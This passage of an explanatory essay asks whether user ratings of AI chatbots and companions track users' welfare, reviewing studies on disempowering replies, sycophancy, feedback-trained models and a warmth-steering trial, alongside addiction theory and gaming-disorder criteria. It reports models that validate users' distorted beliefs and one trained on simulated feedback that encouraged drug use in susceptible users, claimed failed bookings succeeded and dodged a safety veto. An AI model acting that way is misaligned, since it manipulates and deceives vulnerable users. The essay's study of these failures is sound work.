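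Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumb up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three types and across subject areas. The most likely reason is that these users got what they asked for. They typically asked "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", received a confident answer and accepted it. When Claude distorted reality, it mostly validated what the user already believed and seldom made things up. The researchers suggest that the ratings may show the weakness of short-term preferences as a training signal, but they also allow that people may have a robust desire to defer.

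The pattern changed in conversations with signs that the potential had been *actualised*, meaning that the user had adopted a distorted view or acted against their own values. For value judgements and actions, the share of thumbs-up fell well below average. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude, then come back to say "it wasn't me". The method accounts for part of this drop, because the classifier often identified these cases by expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation rarely give it a thumbs-up. Actualised reality distortion, by contrast, still got above-average ratings. Someone convinced of a conspiracy by a chatbot thinks they have learned something important and sees no harm to report.

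Ratings can therefore reflect a loss if the user notices it and returns to the same conversation. User (b) would notice the lost sleep but might not connect it with any particular chat. The study doesn't show how such people rate their sessions, because it compared thumbs-up rates by type of distortion, not by degree of reliance.

These data are observational, so nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. People who ask a chatbot to judge their marriage may give more thumbs-up whatever it tells them. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so it can't show which reply pleased the user.

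Sharma and colleagues then examined a preference model of the kind Anthropic uses in training, which had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations designed to elicit a disempowering reply, kept the 360 most likely to produce one, and sampled 32 replies to each. Choosing the reply that the preference model scored highest didn't change the rate of disempowering replies much, so the covariance in the formula above was close to zero. The preference model didn't reproduce the lean towards disempowerment in the raw thumbs ratings, but it did little to prevent disempowering replies either.

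One published example shows how hard such replies are to judge. A user with a work deadline, who hadn't eaten by one in the afternoon, asked the AI to "just decide for me". One reply told the user to stop working and eat at once. Another gave nearly the same advice but left the decision to the user. The preference model scored the first 0.838 and the second −0.139, which on the Bradley-Terry scale would mean a 73% chance that people prefer the first. The grader classified the first as disempowering. But a hungry person who can't think straight may be better off with a plain instruction, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grader sometimes distinguished between replies only by whether they included a phrase like "you know best".

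### Agreement, trust and the wish to return

Experiments can provide the comparison that rating data lack. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models sided with the user. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed what the person had done in 51% of cases.

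They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in such a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with an AI that either affirmed them or didn't. In these live chats, those who had talked to the affirming model rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than the others did and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation.

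People also preferred the replies that had this effect on them. They rated sycophantic responses 9–15% higher in quality across the experiments, and in the live chats they were 13% more inclined to use the model again. They trusted it more, and many called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". Telling them the advice came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its influence.

These results cover a single session and measure whether participants intended to return, not whether they did. Longer experiments, such as a four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI, are closer to the four users' situation. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral condition, because participants tended to take neutral replies as agreement. The difference in ratings could therefore arise because participants liked praise, disliked criticism, or both.

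A defender of premise 4 can fairly reply to these results that if people enjoy hearing that they were right, their higher ratings accurately track their enjoyment. Sycophancy may still harm their judgement and perhaps their friendships, but that is an objection to premise 2, the claim that what people enjoy is what is good for them. The sycophancy research is much stronger evidence that approval can diverge from welfare than that it can diverge from pleasure.

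### When only a few users are susceptible

So far, the calculations have used one covariance for everybody. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used an older set of simulations to show what can happen if a model can tell its users apart. The team took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models.

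In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use or violence, and rewarded it for encouraging them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another, a booking tool failed without the user's knowledge. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

Not every therapy user would realistically reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did to 2%. Background notes described these users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. The model learned to behave harmfully with the 2% and properly with nearly everyone else. The result also held when the clues in the notes were less direct.

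The formula shows why this harm would barely change an average. Suppose that selection raises value by 1.25 for 98% of users and lowers it by 0.48 for the other 2%, as in the first and last rows of the table. The average gain is about 1.22. A company that measured average welfare perfectly would see a gain only slightly smaller than if nobody had been harmed. Standard tests might not reveal the harm either. When Williams and colleagues ran public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity on the model trained with 2% susceptible users, it scored no worse than the original model.

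Fixes were hard to find. Adding ordinary safety data until it made up as much as 75% of the training mix improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using a second AI to veto harmful conversations before the model trained on them helped in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead by commenting on the weather at their destination.

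These simulations involved no real people, and the researchers designed the settings to reward bad behaviour. Later work with real users has found milder effects. In Meta's test of heart reactions, each version of the model answered at least a million prompts. Han and colleagues found that the version trained with the largest weight on hearts had started to end conversations unnecessarily, presumably because people often react warmly to a goodbye. The reward clearly no longer measured what it was meant to measure, though it made conversations shorter, the opposite of what one would fear for user (b).

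It remains unclear whether training on real feedback teaches a model to single out susceptible users. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential was more common in conversations with vulnerable, attached or reliant users. Targeting would produce this pattern, but so would a model that complied equally with everyone, if these users asked for verdicts and scripts more often.

Ratings may not be the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites conflicting evidence about models that have had no feedback training. One group of researchers found sycophancy in them, but a later attempt to repeat the result on OpenAI's base models failed. If models pick up some of the habit from the human writing they first learn from, a company that stopped using ratings would still have to train it out.

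## Enjoying, wanting and being unable to stop

Removing a chatbot's flattery would not by itself help user (b), who rates each evening a 9 while trying and failing to stop. Psychologists and economists have tried to explain why people keep doing things against their better judgement, and their theories differ on what happens to the pleasure as people continue.

### Liking, wanting, habit and compulsion

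Enjoyment, which psychologists often call liking, usually goes together with wanting, because people mostly want what they have enjoyed before. But either can occur without the other. A swimmer who has to drag herself to the pool every morning may love the water once she is in it. Someone else may want to open a news app for the tenth time in an evening, even though he expects to be bored.

In the oldest psychological sense, a habit is an action that a familiar situation triggers while the person's attention is elsewhere. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking, and the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking as he spoke. Finishing food had always been his cue to light up. This kind of habit can't explain user (b)'s behavior, because user (b) notices every night what is happening. Economists use "habit formation" more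 broadly, for any case where using something more today leads a person to use it more later.

Heavy use is measured only in hours, so users (a) and (b) are both heavy users, but only user (b) clearly uses the companion compulsively. User (c) is harmed but has never tried to cut down, so it is doubtful whether "compulsive" applies. User (d) felt regret only afterwards. Clinicians who diagnose gaming disorder use more detailed criteria, but they too require more than long hours.

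### How wanting can grow without liking

The best-known theory of how wanting and liking separate comes from research on drugs. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review the evidence for a theory that they first proposed in 1993. It combines three claims about the mesolimbic dopamine system, a set of brain pathways involved in reward:

- Repeated, intermittent drug use makes this system react more strongly in vulnerable people, a change known as *sensitisation*.
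- Sensitisation lasts for months or years after the person stops taking the drug.
- The system produces wanting, especially when something reminds the person of the reward, but it does not produce pleasure.

If all three are true, places and objects associated with the drug will trigger a stronger and stronger urge to take it, even if the drug becomes less pleasant. Robinson and Berridge put this kind of "wanting" in quotation marks because a person can have it without being aware of any desire.

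The third claim surprised the researchers who made it. Like most researchers in the 1980s, they had believed that dopamine caused pleasure. They tested this belief on rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two key brain regions never ate or drank on their own, but they licked their lips as usual when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food more eagerly but showed no more signs of pleasure when they ate it. In later studies of people, drugs that suppress dopamine reduced how much participants said they wanted a reward but not how much they said they liked it.

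Another experiment shows why relying on what people say they want is risky. Cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. The dose was too small to produce pleasure or a measurable effect on the heart, and the users said both buttons were worthless. They still pressed the cocaine button more often. If wanting can work this way outside the laboratory, a survey that asks people how strongly they feel drawn to an app could underestimate how strongly they are drawn to it.

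Some theorists object that addiction can't be compulsive, because people with addictions respond to prices and threats and often choose when to take a drug. Robinson and Berridge agree that the urge to take a drug is not physically irresistible, but argue that someone can resist an unusually intense desire many times and still eventually give in. For example, suppose someone resists 99 of every 100 urges and has ten urges a day. Their chance of getting through a week without giving in is 0.99<sup>70</sup>, or about 49%. User (b) could therefore be resisting nearly every urge to open the app and still fail at every attempt to stop.

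An older theory holds that addicts keep taking a drug mainly to escape withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge accept that many addicts do this, and that weakened self-control also matters. But cocaine withdrawal is fairly mild, and people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended, which a lasting change in wanting would explain. Robinson and Berridge are defending their own theory, and other researchers still favour explanations based on withdrawal or habit. The evidence that wanting is separate from liking is stronger than the evidence that sensitisation is the main cause of addiction.

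It is much less certain that the theory applies to behaviour without drugs. Robinson and Berridge designed it to explain drug addiction, and most people who try a drug don't become addicted to it. Among those who try heroin, 25–40% do. Robinson and Berridge now think some people become sensitised to an activity without taking a drug. In brain scans, pictures of food, gambling or sex produce unusually strong responses in people who binge-eat, gamble compulsively or have sought treatment for compulsive sexual behaviour. These studies mostly compare people who already have a problem with people who don't, so they can't show whether repeating the activity caused the difference.

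The most persuasive evidence comes from Parkinson's disease. Up to 45% of patients who take medicines that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may experience strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. Some patients also crave the dopamine-boosting drug L-Dopa, though they don't like it any more than other patients do. So changes in the dopamine system can make people pursue ordinary activities compulsively. Drugs caused the changes in these patients, however, so this evidence doesn't show that an entertaining app could do the same.

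### Rational addiction

Economists start from choices and leave the brain out. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988), a person becomes addicted while planning ahead and doing what is best by their own standards. Satisfaction at any moment depends on present use *c*, on everything else the person consumes, and on a stock *S* of past use. The stock grows with use and fades at a rate *d*:

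$$\frac{dS}{dt} = c - dS$$

A person is potentially addicted to something if using more of it now leads them to use more of it later. Past use must therefore make present use more valuable, and by enough to outweigh the future costs. In the simplest version of the model, this happens when

$$(\sigma + 2d)\,\alpha_{cS} > -\alpha_{SS}$$

Here *α<sub>cS</sub>* is how much past use raises the value of a little more use now, −*α<sub>SS</sub>* is how quickly the effects of further past use worsen as past use accumulates, and *σ* is the rate at which the person discounts the future. Impatient people are thus more prone to harmful addictions. Becker and Murphy apply this broad definition to jogging, music and religion as well as to cigarettes.

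In a harmful addiction, past use makes the same amount of present use less satisfying overall, even as it makes doing without harder. Some invented scores for an evening show how both can be true:

| | With the companion | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| A year later | 7 | 3 | 4 |

After a year, the person's enjoyment of evenings with the companion has fallen from 9 to 7, but their enjoyment of evenings without it has fallen further, from 6 to 3. They therefore have more reason to choose the companion than before, even though they enjoy it less. This looks just like wanting more and liking less, though the model has no separate system for wanting. Session ratings would show only the first drop, because the app doesn't ask for a rating on evenings when nobody opens it.

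The theory fits user (c), who accepts the damage and has no wish to stop. If user (c) foresaw all this and still thought the companion worthwhile, Becker and Murphy would say nothing has gone wrong with the choice. The theory fits user (b) less well, because in their model a person who decides it is best to quit a strong addiction quits abruptly, and has no reason to make a plan in the morning and break it at night.

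### Present bias

A second economic account explains the broken plans by giving the present special weight. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997), people's preferences change as the moment of choice approaches, which gives them a motive to restrict their own future choices. The usual formula gives the value, as a person sees it at time *t*, of what happens now and later:

$$U_t = u_t + \beta\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\delta^k u_{t+k}$$

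The factor *δ* discounts each further period by the same proportion. The factor *β*, which is less than 1 for a person with *present bias*, reduces the weight of everything in the future. *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Laibson, 2010) illustrates the idea with a choice between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute one in an hour. A present-biased person may take the short massage now, yet choose the longer one if both are postponed by a week, although the extra wait is still one hour.

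Suppose a late session with the companion is worth 5 to user (b) at the time and −8 the next day, because of tiredness and bad work. Set *β* at 0.5 and, for simplicity, *δ* at 1. In the morning, both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so the session is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 8 = −1.5, and user (b) resolves to go to bed early. At eleven that night, only the harm is in the future, so the session is worth 5 − 0.5 × 8 = +1, and user (b) opens the app. This can happen every day. User (b) still honestly rates the session highly, because it was pleasant and the harm hasn't happened yet.

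Making a product more enjoyable can leave a user worse off, even without flattery or deception. Suppose another user has a milder bias, *β* = 0.7. At night, the session is worth 5 − 0.7 × 8 = −0.6, so this person goes to bed. If the company then raises the pleasure of the conversations from 5 to 7, the session is worth +1.4 at night, and the person stays up for 7 in pleasure and 8 in later harm. The ratings have gone up and the enjoyment is real, but this user is worse off by 1.

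The formula doesn't settle whether the morning judgement deserves more respect than the one at night. Unlike rational addiction, it predicts that people who are aware of their bias will be willing to restrict themselves in advance, and perhaps even pay to do so, whereas a perfectly consistent planner has no use for such a restriction.

### Paying people to put their phones down

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested habit formation and self-control in an experiment with 1,933 American adults. They recruited Android users through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in spring 2020 and installed an app that recorded how long people spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants initially averaged 153 minutes a day. The researchers then randomly gave some of them a bonus for cutting down, and separately gave some a tool for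 setting limits.

The bonus paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. It reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. People in this group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Using less had made it easier to keep using less, as both habit formation and rational addiction would predict.

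But people didn't plan ahead as rational addicts should. The researchers had told them about the bonus three weeks before it began, and cutting down early would have made the later reduction easier. Participants understood this and correctly predicted that the effect of the bonus would last. Yet they reduced their use beforehand by only about 5 minutes a day, roughly 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for people who fully act on that knowledge.

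The second tool let people set a daily limit for each app, which took effect the next day. When they reached the limit, the phone closed the app, and most participants could get more time only after a delay or not at all. Nobody paid them to use the tool, but 78% still had limits strict enough to restrict their use at the end of the experiment. Access to the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks. These results are hard to explain if people plan with perfect consistency. However, the surveys had guided participants through setting limits, and simply offering the feature would probably have had less effect.

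From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. This is more than the 22 minutes they observed because, in their model, giving in today increases tomorrow's temptation, so habits amplify overuse. The estimate depends on assumptions about how demand and habits work. The participants were also volunteers, more educated and more often female than American adults in general, and the first months of the pandemic had given most of them more free time.

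Overuse varies widely between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates it at under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. At the start, 42% had said they used their phones the right amount. Even so, most participants thought their phones made their lives better, and Allcott and colleagues point out that a product can be worth having even for people who use it more than they would like.

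The experiment is evidence of widespread overuse, but it doesn't show that a third of social media use is compulsive in the way user (b)'s is. The benefits of cutting down were modest. The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, and had no detectable effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

### Four weeks with a friendlier AI

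None of these studies tested an AI that behaves like a friend. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested one in a large randomised trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They measured both liking and something close to wanting over a period of weeks.

Kirk and colleagues needed versions of one model that differed in warmth but not much else. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. A *steering vector* is another such list, which researchers add at one stage of the processing to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. The team trained theirs on about 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. Adding the whole vector (a setting of +1) made the model joke,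 confide in the user and claim feelings and experiences. Subtracting it (−1) made the model cold and formal. Users could not talk the model out of either manner, though they often can when the manner comes only from a written instruction.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census by age, gender and race. They talked to one of five versions of the model (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1) for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a model that either remembered earlier conversations or didn't. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions a month later. After every conversation, people in the main trial rated the model from 0 to 100 for how likeable, engaging and helpful it was. The study measured *separation distress* by asking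 them once a week how far they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over.

The differences between the warm versions (above 0) and the cold ones (below 0) were as follows, in points out of 100 unless marked otherwise:

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
| Likeable, average over the month | +5.4 |
| Helpful, average over the month | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
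| Separation distress | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (no clear difference) |

The warm models' advantage in engagingness fell by 62% over the month. Only about half of that came from the warm models' scores, which dropped by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points in all. The rest came from the cold models' scores, which rose by 0.19 points a session. Separation distress, meanwhile, increased by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster for the warmer ones. Most of that increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose their daily conversations altogether, which is naturally sadder than stopping for a weekend.

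Fading excitement is not a bad sign in itself. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty of a human friendship also wears off while the attachment deepens. They find the pattern worrying because people felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by the warmer models, and had no measurable health benefit. The trial was precise enough to rule out all but very small differences in emotional health between warm and cold models. But every participant talked to an AI, so the comparison can't show whether doing so helped or harmed them.

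The moderately warm version, at +0.5, was the most engaging, and it produced the strongest attachment and the greatest desire for future AI companionship. At +1, people found the model overbearing and liked it less. A company that adjusted warmth to maximise ratings would therefore have chosen the version that people were saddest to lose, even without intending to create attachment. Companies may be moving towards that level of warmth, since the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as the experimental model at +0.28.

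### Who came to want it more and like it less

Averages can't show whether the same people lost enjoyment and gained wanting, so Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals. They fitted one trend to each person's ratings of how likeable and engaging the model was and another to the person's separation distress, then sorted people by whether each trend went up or down:

| | Wanting up | Wanting down |
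|---|---|---|
| Liking up | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking down | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.0% of people whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency, which overstates the evidence. Any two trends sort people into four groups, and about a quarter would land in each if the trends were unrelated and each was as likely to rise as to fall. Here wanting rose for 68.2% of people and liking fell for 41.1%, so if the two had been unrelated, 68.2% × 41.1%, or 28.0%, would have ended up in the dependency group. The real figure was lower, which means that liking and wanting tended to move together. The method also counts a slight drop in liking the same as a collapse.

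The comparison between versions is more informative, because the researchers assigned them at random. Roughly 25% of people who talked to a warm model fell into the dependency group, against 21% of those who talked to a cold one, which is one more person for every 23. The difference was larger between people who discussed personal matters with a warm model and those who discussed politics with a cold one, at one more person for every 11. The first result is borderline. Its *p*-value of 0.025 comes from a test for an effect in one direction only, and a test for either direction would have given about 0.05. The second result is statistically much firmer (*p* = 0.002), but it combines the effect of the model's warmth with that of the topic.

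Even a real difference might have little to do with wanting and could mostly reflect novelty wearing off. Users gave the cold models low ratings at first and came to like them more, so fewer of these users had a downward trend in liking. If wanting rose for 68% of users in both groups, a gap of about 6 points in the share whose liking fell would be enough to produce the whole 4-point difference.

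Another problem is that wanting was measured by how sad people said they felt that the conversations were over. That is different from an urge to start one, and even more different from the unconscious, cue-driven "wanting" that Robinson and Berridge describe. Liking was also self-reported. Kirk and colleagues did include one behavioural test, in which people could use some unpaid time to say goodbye to the AI. After a month, 44% did so, and they were twice as likely to do it as people who had had only one session. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the month-long and single-session studies, and goodbyes were not clearly more common with warm models than with cold ones.

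The steering made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier. As the setting increased from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used, the model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. Some of the attachment may therefore be a response to agreement. More importantly, the trial couldn't detect compulsive use. The researchers paid participants to turn up for a few minutes every weekday, so the trial didn't test whether they would open the app unprompted or have trouble stopping. The results make it plausible that attachment to a friendly AI can grow while enjoyment fades, but they don't show how often people end up like user (b). Later chatbot trials address that question more directly.

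### When the enjoyment lasts

Robinson and Berridge see little evidence that people with addictions usually stop enjoying their drug. They accept some of the blame for popular accounts in which only the craving remains, because a diagram in their 1993 paper showed liking in decline. Their theory requires only that wanting grow more than liking. In a ten-year study of drinkers that they cite, those who developed an alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more over the years, while their liking for it "remained high and stable". Present bias can also make it hard to stop doing something one still enjoys, as with user (b) in the worked example, who fully enjoys every session.

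If user (b)'s enjoyment is fading, ratings can in principle show it, with nines turning into sevens and then sixes while the hours stay the same. But the company would have to follow individual users over months to notice, since one person's decline disappears in an average that includes thousands of happy newcomers. Even then, a product team may well conclude that the companion has become dull and make it more engaging. A side-by-side test would not reveal the problem either, since the warm models in Kirk and colleagues' trial still scored higher than the cold ones on the last day.

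If the enjoyment lasts, the company can't tell user (b) from user (a) by their ratings, even if it removes every error of memory, wording and non-response. Premise 3 then holds for user (b), so a critic has to attack premise 2 instead, which requires evidence of harm from outside the session.

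## What the gaming disorder criteria say, and why they are disputed

Clinicians look for harm outside the session when they decide whether someone's video gaming is a disorder, and they have two official definitions to use. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association listed *internet gaming disorder* in the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, as a condition that needs more research. In 2019 the World Health Organization (WHO) made *gaming disorder* a full diagnosis in the eleventh revision of its International Classification of Diseases, the ICD-11.

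### The two sets of criteria

Nagata, Helmer and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use*, print the two lists side by side. In shortened form, and grouped by subject, they look like this:

| Subject | ICD-11 | DSM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Impaired control over gaming | Failed attempts to control gaming |
| Other interests | Gaming takes priority over other interests and daily activities | Loss of interest in earlier hobbies |
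| Problems | Gaming continues or escalates despite negative consequences | Excessive gaming continues although the person knows of the problems |
| Serious losses | (part of the impairment requirement) | A relationship, job or educational opportunity lost or put at risk |
| Preoccupation | – | Being preoccupied with games |
| Withdrawal | – | Symptoms when gaming is taken away |
| Tolerance | – | A need to spend more and more time gaming |
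| Deception | – | Lying to family, therapists or others about the amount of gaming |
| Escape | – | Gaming to escape or relieve a bad mood |
| **Number required** | All three | Any five of the nine |

Most of the items are self-explanatory, but the ICD-11 and DSM-5 define impaired control differently. The ICD-11 counts trouble controlling when a person starts or stops playing, or how often, how long, how intensely or in what setting they play. To meet the DSM-5 item, the person must have tried to limit their gaming and failed.

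Neither list includes a criterion about enjoyment. A person could meet every criterion whether they loved each session or were bored by all of them. The closest is the DSM-5's escape criterion, which covers playing to relieve feelings such as guilt, anxiety or helplessness, but it concerns why a person plays, not how much they enjoy it.

### When heavy play becomes a disorder

In addition to the other criteria, the ICD-11 entry requires that the gaming result in "marked distress or significant impairment" in an important area of life, such as family, education or work. The entry appears in *Gaming disorder*, a page in the French medical index CISMeF. The DSM-5 has a similar requirement. Such impairment, usually called *functional impairment*, means that the person can no longer do things they need to do, like holding down a job or keeping up with school.

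Because the ICD-11 uses the phrase "distress or impairment", a person who still does well at work but is miserable about being unable to stop gaming could qualify. The entry for the online form of the disorder in Find-A-Code's *6C51.0 Gaming disorder, predominantly online* mentions impairment but not distress, so the same person would not qualify under that wording.

The pattern normally has to last at least twelve months, so a student who plays a new game heavily for one summer would not normally be diagnosed. Clinicians can shorten the period if the symptoms are severe and all the other requirements are met. Musetti, Floros and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, stress that clinicians should not diagnose the disorder from frequent gaming alone.

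The ICD-11 has a second category, *hazardous gaming*, for people who don't meet the criteria for gaming disorder but whose play raises the risk of harm to themselves or others. According to World Of Taxonomy's *Hazardous gaming*, the risk may come from the hours spent playing, from neglect of other activities or from the consequences of playing, and people often keep playing this way even though they know about the risk. Long hours can therefore justify a doctor's advice, but not a diagnosis of gaming disorder.

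### What "five of nine" permits

The ICD-11 requires all three of its features, so there is only one way to meet them. The DSM-5 accepts any five or more of nine, and the number of qualifying combinations is

$$\binom{9}{5}+\binom{9}{6}+\binom{9}{7}+\binom{9}{8}+\binom{9}{9} = 126+84+36+9+1 = 256$$

Exactly half of the 512 possible combinations of symptoms contain five or more, since each of these can be paired with the combination of four or fewer symptoms that it leaves out.

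Two patients with the same diagnosis may have very little in common. Suppose the first is preoccupied with games, gets irritable without them, needs more and more time, lies about the hours and plays to escape low moods. The second also plays to escape low moods, but has failed to cut down, has dropped all other hobbies, carries on despite knowing the problems and has lost a job. They share one symptom. (They must share at least one, because two sets of five can't fit into nine without overlapping.)

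Nagata and colleagues reply that many DSM-5 diagnoses use a symptom threshold and produce the same variety. That is a fair answer to the complaint about variety, but not to the problem raised by the first patient, who has five symptoms without having lost control of anything. Only the distress-or-impairment requirement separates this patient from an enthusiast who is embarrassed about the hobby.

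Among high-risk adolescents interviewed in Korea, 32.4% met the DSM-5 criteria and 6.4% met the stricter ICD-11 criteria. Castro-Calvo, King and colleagues cite this difference in *Expert appraisal of criteria for assessing gaming disorder* as a sign that the ICD-11 produces fewer false alarms. Musetti and colleagues accept that it may, but warn that a higher threshold can also miss people who need help. Nobody knows how many of those adolescents really had a disorder, so the percentages can't show whether the ICD-11 avoided false alarms or missed real cases.

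### Signs that keen players share

In 2007 the psychologists Charlton and Danforth published a study of online game players that separated addiction from *high engagement*, meaning keen but healthy play. They treated some criteria, such as withdrawal and conflict with the rest of life, as core signs of addiction. They treated thinking about the game a lot, wanting more of it and getting a buzz from playing as peripheral, because keen players do these too. On this view pleasure is a sign of engagement, and a clinician can learn little from it about whether the player is in trouble.

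Castro-Calvo and colleagues tested how far experts accept such a division, in a study that they published in 2021. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds, anonymously, and see how the rest of the group answered before they reconsider. The team listed 200 experts around the world, invited 40 and ended with a panel of 29, of whom 24 had both treated patients and done research. For each criterion the panellists rated three things from 1 to 5:

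- *Diagnostic validity*: how far the criterion is a feature of the condition.
- *Clinical utility*: how well it distinguishes normal from problematic gaming.
- *Prognostic value*: how well it predicts that the problem will last or return.

If at least 80% of the panel rated a criterion "very" or "extremely" important, that counted as agreement to include it. If 20% or fewer did so, that counted as agreement to exclude it. After three rounds, these were the percentages who had given one of the two top ratings:

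| Criterion | Validity | Utility | Prognosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DSM-5** | | | |
| Preoccupation | 75.9 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| Withdrawal | 31.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| Tolerance | 6.9 | 10.3 | 3.4 |
| Failed attempts to control gaming | 93.1 | 86.2 | 82.8 |
| Loss of other interests | 82.8 | 55.2 | 58.6 |
| Continuing despite known problems | 89.7 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| Deception | 10.3 | 17.2 | 13.8 |
| Escape | 24.1 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
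| Losing or risking a relationship, job or education | 93.1 | 86.2 | 86.2 |
| **ICD-11** | | | |
| Impaired control | 93.1 | 93.1 | 82.8 |
| Priority over other activities | 82.8 | 79.3 | 75.9 |
| Continuing despite negative consequences | 93.1 | 96.6 | 86.2 |
| Functional impairment | 100 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

Preoccupation shows most clearly why the three questions need separate answers. Twenty-two of the 29 panellists thought it an important feature of the disorder, but only nine thought it important for telling the disorder apart from normal play. Both people with the disorder and people who simply love games think about games all the time. Escape got even fewer votes for utility, three out of 29. Charlton and Danforth had counted withdrawal as core, but the panel disagreed.

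The ICD-11 items did much better. Three of the four passed on every question, and the fourth, priority over other activities, missed the threshold for utility by one vote. The DSM-5 items that passed on every question were the ones with close counterparts in the ICD-11. The first of the two imaginary patients, who has preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, deception and escape, meets the DSM-5's diagnostic threshold with the five items that the panel did not agree to include on any question.

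Panellists could also propose their own criteria. Craving, or strong wanting, got 69% for validity but only 37.9% for utility. Damage to health, including serious loss of sleep, got 86.2% for validity and 69% for utility. If the panel is right, craving alone is poor evidence of a disorder, and a clinician learns more from how the person acts on it and the harm that results.

Eleven of the panellists belonged to the WHO's advisory group on gaming disorder, which gave them a stake in the ICD-11. But their votes can't explain the whole result, because 28 panellists, including at least 17 of the 18 outside the group, rated continuing to play despite negative consequences as important for distinguishing problem gaming. A more serious limit is that a Delphi study measures agreement, and experts can agree on something false. The panel also included no patients and no specialists in game studies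 or anthropology. Castro-Calvo and colleagues say their study does not validate the criteria, which would take research on people in treatment.

### The dispute of 2017 and 2018

Some researchers objected to having a diagnosis at all. *Scholars’ open debate paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder* (Aarseth, Bean and colleagues, 2017) includes a letter in which 26 scholars had asked the WHO to withdraw its proposal. They accepted that some players have serious problems, but doubted that a new disorder was the right explanation. Most of the ten commentaries that followed defended the diagnosis. The critics, with some changes of authorship, replied in *A weak scientific basis for gaming disorder* (van Rooij, Ferguson and colleagues, 2018).

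Aarseth and colleagues first objected that clinical studies were few and small, and that some survey respondents gave extreme answers as a joke, which inflated estimates of how common the problem was. Griffiths, Kuss and colleagues replied in *Problematic gaming exists and is an example of disordered gaming* (2017) that this was out of date, citing at least seven nationally representative surveys and more than 30 brain-imaging studies. Van Rooij and colleagues were not persuaded by the number of studies. They objected that most of the surveys covered largely healthy people, and they knew of only three publications on the disorder, out of dozens, that shared their data openly. They argued that a formal diagnosis needs better evidence than an ordinary research topic does, because it affects people who never took part in the research.

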